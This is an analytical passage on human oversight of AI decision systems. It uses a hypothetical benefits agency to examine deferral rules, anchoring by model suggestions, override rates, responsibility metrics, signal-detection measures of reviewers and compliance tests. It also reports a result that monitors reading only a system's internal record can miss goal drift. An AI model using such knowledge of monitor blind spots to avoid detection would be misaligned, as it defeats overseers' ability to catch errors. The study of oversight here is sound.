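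Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so under the reject option it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. If the doctor has tests that the model lacks, the model should sometimes defer even when it is fairly confident. By the same reasoning, they suggest that a model should defer less often on a group that the doctor treats unfairly. They tested the method with simulated decision-makers because data on real decisions were hard to obtain.

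Mozannar and Sontag derive the best possible rule when every wrong answer costs the same. The system should defer when

max p(y | x) ≤ P(person is right | x).

The left side is the probability of the most likely label, and the right side is the chance that the person would label this case correctly. If the model's confidence on a housing claim is 0.80, the claim should go to a caseworker who labels 90% of such claims correctly, but not to one who labels 70% correctly.

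To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible labels. For each training case, the model loses

−log q(y) − 1[m = y] · log q(defer)

where *q* is the model's set of probabilities over the labels and "defer", *y* is the true label and *m* is the person's answer. The second term counts only when the person was right, so training encourages deferral only on cases like those. This requires past cases for which the developer knows both the person's answer and the true label.

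The classifier and the deferral rule learn together, so the classifier can specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate labels with a straight line. The person is always right about the larger group. A classifier trained alone would have to fit both groups and would probably fit neither, but joint training lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person. This makes the combined system more accurate, but it also makes the classifier dependent on the person. If the agency later replaced its caseworkers with the classifier, the classifier would be deciding cases it had never learned to handle.

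Learning to defer aims for accurate decisions, not to preserve human control. If the model is more accurate than the caseworkers on every kind of claim, the best rule under this objective refers no claims to them. An agency that wants a person to examine certain decisions, such as stopping a family's payments, has to require that separately.

Newer versions of the method also control what the person sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and a source of extra information together, before it reads the source. For each expert, the system finds the source that minimises the expected loss plus the source's fee, with "no extra information" as one of the choices. It then compares the experts, including the cost of consulting each one. At the agency, the system might send one claim to a housing specialist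 and pay for the tenancy record, but send another to a generalist with only the application form.

Montreuil and colleagues show that a seemingly natural way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can pick the wrong expert. In one example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without extra information. But with exponential losses, the method scores each expert as twice the square root of the product of the two penalties, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It picks the second expert, whose score is lower, because the first expert's score includes the penalty for extra information that should not be used. Montreuil and colleagues propose a different training method that avoids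 this mistake.

Even with a sound training method, the system pays for information only if the predicted benefit exceeds the fee. A letter from a farm could explain why a seasonal worker had several employers in one year. If no such letter had corrected an error in the training cases, the system would be unlikely to request one, and a caseworker who received the claim would see only the suspicious record.

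### How many errors review can correct

The choice of cases sets a limit on what review can achieve. Suppose a model makes *E* errors, and let *r* be the share of them that the software sends to people. Reviewers then see rE errors. If they recognise and correct a share *d* of these, which is their detection rate, they correct

r × d × E

errors, and (1 − rd)E remain. The share corrected can't exceed either *r* or *d*.

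Suppose the agency's model labels 10,000 new claims and gets 600 wrong. The agency refers the 1,000 claims with the lowest confidence, and 300 of the errors are among them, so *r* is 0.5. A perfect reviewer would correct all 300, or half of the model's errors. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% would correct 180, or 30% of the model's errors, and leave 420 uncorrected.

Referring claims by confidence is much better than referring them at random. A random 1,000 claims would contain about 60 errors, of which the same reviewer would correct 36. But referral by confidence still leaves 9,000 claims unreviewed, and the 300 errors among them remain however carefully the caseworkers read the other 1,000.

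The agency could raise *r* by referring more claims, but this may lower *d*. Suppose it refers 2,000 claims, which contain 400 of the errors, without hiring anyone. Caseworkers then have half as much time for each claim, and suppose their detection rate falls from 60% to 40% as a result. They would correct 160 errors, 20 fewer than before, although the agency could report that it had doubled the number of claims reviewed.

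The formula includes only corrections, but reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones. If they did so on 5% of the 700 correct outputs among the original 1,000 referrals, they would add 35 errors, and review would reduce the total by 145 instead of 180.

An average can also hide a group that receives no protection. If honest seasonal workers are as common among the new claims as among the old ones, about 140 of the 10,000 claims come from them. The model marks all of these claims as fraudulent with a confidence of 0.97, and the agency refers none of them. For these claimants *r* is zero, so better training for reviewers would not help them.

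### Confident errors

Researchers call errors of this kind "unknown unknowns". A claim on which the model's confidence is 0.55 is a known unknown, because the agency can see from the low confidence that the answer may be wrong. The agency has no such signal when the model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.97.

These errors often come from gaps in the training data, such as having no labelled claims from honest seasonal workers. Madras and colleagues cite work by Attenberg and colleagues on how hard it is to train a model to detect its own gaps, particularly for rare cases, and on how people can audit such models.

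Raising the referral threshold can catch confident errors, but people then have to review many more cases. To refer the seasonal workers' claims, the agency would have to refer every claim on which the model's confidence was 0.97 or less, which might be most of its caseload. Learning to defer can do better if its training data include cases on which the model was confident and wrong but a person was right. Without such cases, it misses confident errors, as the reject option does.

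Auditing claims regardless of the model's confidence can find some of these errors. If the agency checked 100 of the 9,000 unreferred claims at random, it would expect to find about three errors and would have about a 79% chance of including at least one honest seasonal worker. But a single case might look like an isolated mistake. Someone who knows that farm workers change employers with the harvest could look for their claims directly, without needing the model to flag them.

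### Missing outcomes

The agency can count its errors only if it eventually learns the right answers, and its own decisions affect which answers it learns. This is the selective labels problem. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

In 140 of the 300 errors among the unreferred claims, the agency stopped an honest seasonal worker's payments, and in the other 160 it paid a fraudulent claim. Nobody investigates a claim that the model has marked as legitimate, so the 160 frauds never enter the records as errors. If 14 of the seasonal workers appeal and win, while the others give up or find work, the agency will record 14 errors in 9,000 claims, a rate of about 0.16%, when the true rate is 3.3%.

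If the agency treats silence as proof that a decision was right, the other 286 errors will enter the next training set as correct labels. The new model will then repeat the old model's errors on these claims, and a test that uses the same records will count them as correct.

Human decisions can create the same problem. Suppose a caseworker phones claimants and clears those whose explanations convince her, without recording what they said. The claims she sends for investigation may look identical in the records to those she clears, but they probably include more fraud. The agency therefore can't use the investigation results to estimate how many of the cleared claims were fraudulent.

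This also limits learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag's training method needs the true label of each past case as well as the person's answer. Montreuil and colleagues assume every training record has a label. If the agency knows the true answer only for claims it investigated, it can't tell how accurate its caseworkers are on the rest.

### Pre-filled answers

When a claim does reach a person, what she sees on the screen can affect her answer. Many labelling tools show the model's suggestion first, for the person to correct. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

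Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators recruited through an online platform. They registered their hypotheses before the experiment. The main test used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal", and could give an excerpt several labels or none. Five people annotated each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

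Each annotator took part in only one of four conditions. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, under the heading "Suggested tags". A third saw the same labels under a heading disclosing that they came from AI. The fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the interface.

The table shows the average share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose, at three levels of agreement.

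| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. Highlighting the labels in advance produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement, 38% compared with 8% in the control group.

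Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on the questions that tested this understanding.

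Schroeder and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 and with a second set of conversations from Boston. With Llama's suggestions, agreement at the three-person level was 65%, lower than with GPT-4 but above the 40% agreement between unassisted annotators and GPT-4's labels.

Other studies they cite support the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues found that analysts who had seen a language model's list of topics produced different lists from those who had not. Overney and colleagues found that people given AI suggestions spent longer labelling, which matches the result here.

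The experiment shows that people who review the same suggestions no longer give independent answers, so five annotators who agree after seeing GPT-4's label provide weaker evidence than five who reached it separately. It doesn't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse. The excerpts often had several defensible labels, and the suggestions may have included some that people had missed. The annotators were also crowdworkers with no connection to the communities they were reading about, so specialists might have resisted the suggestions more. A caseworker who can check a bank statement has better grounds for rejecting a suggestion than someone interpreting a remark about vaccines.

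GPT-4's suggestions changed the annotators' labels enough to alter a study's conclusions. In the control group, where annotators worked without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination decisions, found 4 times. Annotators who saw the suggestions as text found it 19 times in the same conversations, which tied it for second most common. A health department that read the assisted labels might decide to publish more statistics.

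### Anchored labels as test and training data

Developers often measure a model's accuracy by comparing its answers with human labels. This comparison favours the model if people produced the labels by correcting that model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same models against labels from assisted and unassisted annotators. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, and GPT-4's score on one label, "Health Education & Support", rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

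A simple calculation shows why this happens. Let *A* be a model's true accuracy and *d* the detection rate of the people who correct its answers. If they never change a right answer, the corrected labels agree with the model whenever it was right, and also whenever they missed its error. Its measured accuracy is therefore

A + (1 − A)(1 − d).

Suppose the agency builds a test set from 1,000 random claims, and the model gets 940 of them right. Caseworkers who catch 60% of the model's errors correct 36 of the 60 and accept the other 24. Each error they miss counts as a correct answer, so the model matches 964 of the labels and appears to be 96.4% accurate instead of 94%. If the caseworkers had accepted everything, it would have scored 100%.

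Anchored labels can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a competing model gets all 60 of those claims right but is wrong about 50 others, for a true accuracy of 95%. Against the test set's labels, it has errors on those 50 claims and on the 24 where the caseworkers accepted the first model's error, so its measured accuracy is 92.6%. An agency that relied on this test would keep the less accurate model.

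The damage can continue when the labels return as training data. A pseudo-label is recorded as the model's, so the developer can give it less weight or discard it. But once a caseworker accepts a suggestion, the claim is usually recorded as labelled by a person. In FixMatch, that label would move from the unlabelled loss to the supervised loss, where it counts however confident the model is. Arazo and colleagues require a minimum number of human labels in each batch as a safeguard, but those labels would then include the model's old mistakes along with the caseworkers' knowledge. To avoid this, the agency would have to record which labels began as suggestions, and have caseworkers label at least its test claims without seeing the model's answer.

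## Measuring how much a reviewer controls

The agency's software stores the model's output and the final decision on every claim, so a manager can easily work out how often caseworkers override the model. This override rate proves little by itself, because a low rate may mean that the model is good or that caseworkers aren't paying attention, and a high rate may reflect good or bad judgement.

Let *e* be the share of the outputs shown to a reviewer that are wrong, *d* her detection rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that she changes. Then

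override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

The manager knows the override rate but none of the three numbers that determine it. If 5% of the outputs are wrong and the caseworker corrects exactly those, her override rate is 5%. If 30% are wrong and she reverses one claim in twenty at random, it is also 5%. An override rate of 30% could come from a caseworker who corrects every error of a poor model, or from one who distrusts a good model and corrects 60% of its few errors but also reverses 28% of its right answers.

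Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite research in which people relied too heavily on automated outputs and missed errors, and other research in which they overrode accurate outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much. People also decide whether to override for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Some may change outputs to feel needed, while others may accept a doubtful output because overriding it would require them to file a report.

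### The responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the variation in a system's final actions the automation leaves unexplained. They call this share the human's comparative causal responsibility, meaning her actual contribution to the outcomes, which may differ from her duties or her legal liability. When a machine classifies each case and a person then chooses the action, the measure is

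Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

- Y is the automation's output, such as "fraudulent".
- Z is the final action, such as stopping a payment.
- H(Z) is the entropy of the final action, or how uncertain it is before anyone knows the model's output. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the share of cases that end in action *z*. With two possible actions it is 1 bit if they are equally common and 0 if every case ends the same way.
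- H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains once the output is known. It equals −Σ p(y) Σ p(z|y) log₂ p(z|y), which is the entropy of the action among cases with the same output, averaged over the outputs.

The result is 0 if the output completely determines the action, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of the output.

Take the 1,000 claims that the agency refers to its caseworkers, of which the model has classified 300 wrongly. Suppose the model calls 500 of them fraudulent and 500 legitimate, and the reviewer reverses 5% of each group. The final decisions are still split 500 to 500, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Among the claims with either output, 95% end as the model proposed and 5% do not, so

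H(Z|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

and Resp is about 0.29. If all 50 reversals are right, the errors fall from 300 to 250. If the reviewer chose the 50 claims at random, she would be expected to correct 15 errors and to spoil 35 right answers, so the errors would rise to 320. Resp is 0.29 in both cases, because it measures her influence and not the quality of her decisions.

The same calculation gives odd results for other reviewers of these claims. The table assumes that each of them treats the two groups alike.

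| Reviewer | Override rate | Resp | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 0% | 0 | 300 |
| Reverses 50 outputs, all wrong | 5% | 0.29 | 250 |
| Reverses 50 outputs at random | 5% | 0.29 | 320 |
| Corrects all 300 errors | 30% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each claim | 50% | 1 | 500 |
| Reverses every output | 100% | 0 | 700 |

A reviewer who tosses a coin scores higher than a perfect reviewer because the model's output doesn't help predict the toss. The contrarian in the last row scores 0 because the output fully predicts her decision.

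Resp measures a share of uncertainty, not a share of decisions, so a 5% override rate produces a score of 29%. The score also depends on how many claims the model puts in each category. If the model had called 900 of the claims legitimate and 100 fraudulent, a reviewer who reversed 5% of each group would score about 49%. The agency should therefore be careful about comparing scores between offices with different mixes of claims.

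The general formula conditions on everything the automation contributes, including its probabilities as well as its final label. This matters if the caseworker sees the model's confidence. Suppose she reverses every output with a confidence below 0.55 and accepts the rest. An analyst who conditioned only on the labels would credit her with some influence, but her true score is 0 because the confidence determines all her decisions.

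The agency can estimate this measure without knowing which claims were really fraudulent. But the measure assumes that the system is stationary and ergodic, meaning that the underlying probabilities stay the same over time and that a long enough record of decisions reveals them. It also assumes that no information gets lost or garbled inside the system, so whatever the automation does not explain must come from the human.

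### Why the last word may count for little

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon. The weapon classifies each object it detects as a target or as "noise", their word for something that resembles a target but isn't one. An operator sees the classification, combines it with information from her own source, and decides whether to engage. She can overrule the machine in either direction, so her choice alone determines the outcome.

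The calculation uses signal detection theory, which describes how well a person or a machine can tell targets from noise. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence for a target and the average evidence for noise, in standard deviations. A low *d′* means that the two look much alike. The response criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the detector answers "target". A rational operator lowers her criterion when a reliable machine has reported a target and raises it when the machine has reported noise, so the machine influences the final decision even though she makes it.

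In the model, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and it is close to zero when the machine's is more than three times hers. She is almost fully responsible when her sensitivity is more than three times the machine's. Her share is between 40% and 60% when she and the machine are equally good. When they are equally bad, it is between 60% and 80%, because she has little reason to change her mind based on a poor machine's output.

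The operator's share rises when the machine is set to weigh the possible mistakes differently than she does. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% if the weightings are similar. It rises to between 40% and 50% if the response criteria differ by a factor of more than ten, because she then has reason to discount advice based on priorities other than her own.

These figures describe an ideal operator, not observed people. Douer and Meyer assume that she is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has information uncorrelated with the machine's. In their model, a low share is not a sign of negligence, because an operator who knows that the machine is far better than she is should follow it most of the time. The result still undermines the assurance that a human "remains in control", because the operator has little to add even though she has full authority.

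The assumption about separate information would often fail at the agency. A caseworker who reads only the fields the model has already processed can probably contribute less than the calculation assumes, while one who phones the claimant's employer has a source the model lacks. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share only when they add to or exceed what the automation can do.

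They also find that human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements can have the same score, because the same information reaches the same person, who chooses between the same actions. This holds only if that person decides every case. In the agency's queue of 400 flagged claims, caseworkers opened 60, and the default alone determined what happened to the other 340.

### From averages to a single decision

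*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) extends the method to decisions already made. An organisation can calculate Resp from its records, but the calculation assumes stationarity, which does not hold if a caseworker is still learning the job or tires during the day. Douer and Meyer suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods, as they did in laboratory experiments by using only data collected after participants had learned the task.

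Resp cannot describe a single claim, because probabilities cannot be estimated from one output and one action. For single events, Douer and Meyer propose two other scores. One compares the conclusion that follows from all the evidence with those that follow from the system's evidence alone and from the person's evidence alone. This score is 0 if the person's evidence changed nothing, 1 if the system's evidence changed nothing, and 0.5 if each source alone would have led to the same conclusion.

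The other score rates how reasonable her action was, given what she knew when she took it:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action),

where *e* is the constant 2.718 and U is an action's expected utility, or the average value of its possible results. The best available action scores 1. An action whose expected utility is lower by 0.5 scores 0.61, and one that is lower by 3 scores 0.05. The result depends on the scale of the utilities, since multiplying them all by ten would reduce 0.61 to less than 0.01, so an investigator would have to justify the scale before using the score against anyone.

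Their opening example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The loss alone does not show that ignoring the warning was unreasonable. If such systems raise many false alarms, as anti-fraud software often does, a sensible employee will disregard some warnings that later prove correct.

### Detection, false corrections and sensitivity

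To judge the quality of review, the agency needs the two rates that the override rate mixes together, the detection rate *d* and the false-correction rate *f*. A reviewer removes more errors than she adds only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

If 300 of 1,000 claims are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors does more good than harm as long as she wrongly changes fewer than about 26% of the correct claims. If only 20 are wrong, the same reviewer does net harm once she changes more than about 1.2% of the correct ones. Reviewing an accurate model's claims can therefore easily make them less accurate.

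Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Here the "signal" is a wrong output, and the reviewer's sensitivity is

d′ = z(d) − z(f),

where *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who changes right and wrong outputs equally often has a sensitivity of zero, however many she changes. The formula assumes that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows two normal curves of equal width.

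Three hypothetical caseworkers each review the 1,000 referred claims with a sensitivity of about 1.9. They differ only in how much evidence they require before changing an output.

| Caseworker | Detection rate | False-correction rate | Override rate | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% | 0.8% | 10% | 215 |
| Moderate | 60% | 5% | 22% | 155 |
| Eager | 85% | 19% | 39% | 181 |

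The eager and cautious caseworkers are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but a manager who saw only their override rates might conclude that the eager one was four times as vigilant. The cautious caseworker may need permission to change more outputs, and the eager one may need a reminder that most outputs are right. Training in how to recognise fraud might not help either of them.

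In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also treat monitoring as signal detection. They ask whether the relevant information is available, and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Suppose the model marks an honest seasonal worker as fraudulent. The caseworker may miss the error because the file has no letter from the farm, because the letter is on page 40 and she overlooks it, or because she reads it and still takes several employers in one year as a sign of fraud. Her detection rate is the same in all three cases, but the remedy differs.

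### Appropriate reliance

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards of effective oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means intervening on wrong outputs and trusting right ones well enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

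They give no formula for appropriate reliance, but the agency could measure it by having a caseworker record her answer before she sees the model's. Suppose she disagrees with the model on 240 of the 1,000 referred claims, and that she is right on 160 of these and the model is right on 80. After seeing the model's answers, she keeps hers on 120 of the 160 and switches to the model's on 60 of the 80, so her reliance is appropriate in 75% of each group.

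The model alone gets 700 claims right and the caseworker alone gets 780. Together they get 800, which narrowly meets the standard of synergy. If she had deferred to the model on half of the 160 claims instead of a quarter, the joint total would have been 760. Review would still have improved on the model, but a comparison with the model alone would not show that the agency would have done better to let her work without the model.

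In the other 140 errors, the caseworker and the model gave the same wrong answer. A measure based on their disagreements would exclude these errors, and only an independent check of the facts could reveal them. Measuring detection rates and sensitivity also requires known answers, which the agency could get by investigating a sample of reviewed claims or planting errors among them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

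Measures of performance show that a reviewer misses errors but not why. Sterz and colleagues work from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risks and the actions that would reduce them.
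- Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions are intentions suited to the role, such as wanting to reduce risks while taking other people's interests into account.

A caseworker whose "reject" button does nothing lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. A caseworker with a working button but no access to bank statements lacks epistemic access. One who is too tired to concentrate after a double shift may lack self-control. For unfitting intentions, Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of university admissions who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person would have a high Resp, since the system's output would not explain those decisions. A careful reviewer who checks every output of a faultless model and agrees with all of them meets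 the four conditions but has a Resp of 0.

On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They caution against treating this as a legal definition.

Oversight can be more or less effective, and what each condition requires depends on the context. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button within reach, while the overseer of an admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective oversight must be in a given context. The word "sufficient" also makes their account partly true by definition. If a caseworker misses an error, one can always say that her knowledge was insufficient. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding the cause of a failure than for predicting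 how many errors a reviewer will catch.

They also list factors that help or hinder each condition. Training can support all four, while another way to intervene mainly improves causal power. Time pressure can reduce both knowledge and causal power, for example when an override is available for only a moment. Having to justify decisions may make people more attentive or discourage them from overriding at all. Role conflict affects intentions, as when a recruiter must both choose the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them.

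Epistemic access can fail even if the reviewer is diligent. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a monitor that reads only a system's internal record cannot always detect whether the system has drifted from its goal. If two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted, the monitor must give the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one. The same reasoning applies to the agency. If an honest seasonal worker and a fraudster have identical files, a caseworker who applies a consistent standard to the files alone will misjudge one of them. Calling the farm might help her tell them apart, but spending more time on the files would not.

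The conditions may affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured perceptions, and people can feel powerless when they are not. But an overseer who believes her decisions make no difference has less reason to study the case.

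Dull or rushed work can weaken motivation too. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The study was small and qualitative, but it suggests that "review every output" can be a poor instruction even for experts.

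### Human involvement as an oracle machine

A person's influence also depends on what the workflow lets her change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies workflows using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory (the mathematical study of what programs can compute). An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. The outside source is called the oracle, and in this scheme it is the human.

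They count a question as a "real query" only if different answers can send the computation down different branches, and those branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Asking a caseworker to choose the colour of a form letter would not count if the decision on the claim was the same either way. An emergency stop, which ends the process without an output, does not count either. This gives three classes:

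- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real queries. The person can let it finish or halt it, but the output is otherwise fixed by the input. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function that does not depend on her.
- In endpoint action, the machine asks exactly one real query and the person's answer becomes the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program transforms a problem and hands it to the oracle for a final answer.
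- In involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit, and continues computing between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

For example, a driver using a route planner may accept or reject a single route, choose from several finished routes, or help build the route by deciding when to leave, where to stop and what to avoid.

The classes do not match the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop. If the agency's software proposes to stop a payment and a caseworker can only approve or reject the proposal, she is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because nothing happens without her. Chiodo and colleagues would class her role as trivial monitoring. Her role matters more than that name suggests, since rejecting the proposal keeps a family's payments going, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to halt a process can be crucial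 for safety. But she cannot replace the proposal with a smaller deduction or a request for documents.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible. Each real query reveals something about what the machine is doing and lets the person add information, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. They acknowledge that the more often human and machine exchange work, the harder it becomes to say whose contribution caused a bad outcome. Many queries can also hide superficial involvement if the answers barely affect the result.

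The mathematics does not account for human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options, but a person can answer twenty questions and cannot read a list of more than a million routes. Chiodo and colleagues therefore pair the classes with five sources of failure: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They expect fatigue and automation bias to be a particular danger in trivial monitoring, and a confusing interface to matter most in endpoint action, where the outcome depends on one answer. They base these expectations on earlier literature and consultations with start-ups, not on a count of failures in each class.

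It is also hard to tell which class a real system belongs to. An auditor can show that a caseworker's answer matters by finding one claim where it changed the result. To show that her answers never matter, the auditor would have to analyse the whole program, which might ignore or even invert them. Even a real query guarantees only that an answer could make a difference. Li and colleagues add that the scheme takes the human's input as given and does not specify when the system needs it or what justifies relying on it.

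### Testing for compliance

Regulators and auditors have to turn these ideas into tests. The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments as ways to test for this in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been adequately trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a similar check that a human operator can take control at any time.

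The items on an oversight checklist are easy to verify, and some, such as a stop button, are necessary. But most of them show only that the organisation has provided something, not that it works. A caseworker can attend a course on automation bias and still accept every output. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, a checklist can confirm part of a person's causal power but gives much less evidence of her knowledge, concentration or motives.

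In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed and corrected wrong outputs. This tests the effectiveness of oversight directly, but Langer and colleagues warn that it takes expertise and money, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

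Measuring the detection rate precisely would take the agency a lot of work. If a test contained 30 wrong outputs and caseworkers caught 18, their measured detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 75%. With 300 wrong outputs and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to between 54% and 65%. To find 300 naturally occurring errors, the agency would have to investigate all 1,000 referred claims, or about 5,000 claims drawn at random from its caseload.

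Some requirements have no right answer to test against. Fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so two auditors may disagree about whether an overseer missed an unfair decision. It is also unclear how to measure whether someone "remains aware" of automation bias. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so an agency with a perfect score might never run the experiment.

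They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation justifies its design after the fact. The agency could present an override rate of 1% as proof that its model is accurate, or a rate of 20% as proof that its caseworkers are vigilant. To prevent this, it would have to set acceptable detection and false-correction rates before seeing the results.

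## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

An agency can rarely measure its caseworkers' detection rate, because it seldom knows which outputs are wrong. Researchers instead give participants a series of cases with recommendations, make some of the recommendations wrong on purpose, and count how many of those the participants correct.

### Errors of omission and commission

People who rely on an automated aid can make two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the aid raised no alarm, as when a caseworker overlooks a forged payslip because the software did not flag the claim. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker stops an honest seasonal worker's payments because the software flagged the claim as fraudulent, although the file contains a letter from the farm.

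Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or process all the information they have. This would explain both kinds of error, because the caseworker stops looking whether the software gives no warning or a wrong answer.

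Most of the experiments below show participants a recommendation on every case, so they mainly test errors of commission. They provide little evidence about the 9,000 claims that the agency's software never refers to anyone.

### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 people used an AI system that got steadily worse. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were experienced doctors, though the paper calls the participants physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal and could replay a recording as often as they liked.

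The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and could revise both after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before they see the advice.

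Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants could be right only by overriding it. They therefore caught 58% of the wrong outputs and accepted 42%. Someone tossing a coin for each recording would have accepted 50%.

Harder recordings do not explain the fall. The researchers had tested the recordings beforehand to make the blocks similarly difficult, and the group that judged before seeing the AI's output did not become significantly less accurate in its first answers. In each of the last three blocks, participants using the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people judging without it.

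In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the share of right outputs that participants changed, then

0.81 ≈ 0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × d.

Even if participants missed every wrong output in that block, they must have changed almost 10% of the right ones. If they caught 58% of the wrong ones, as they did in the last block, they changed about 16% of the right ones.

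Few participants noticed that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed this decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

### Judging before seeing the advice

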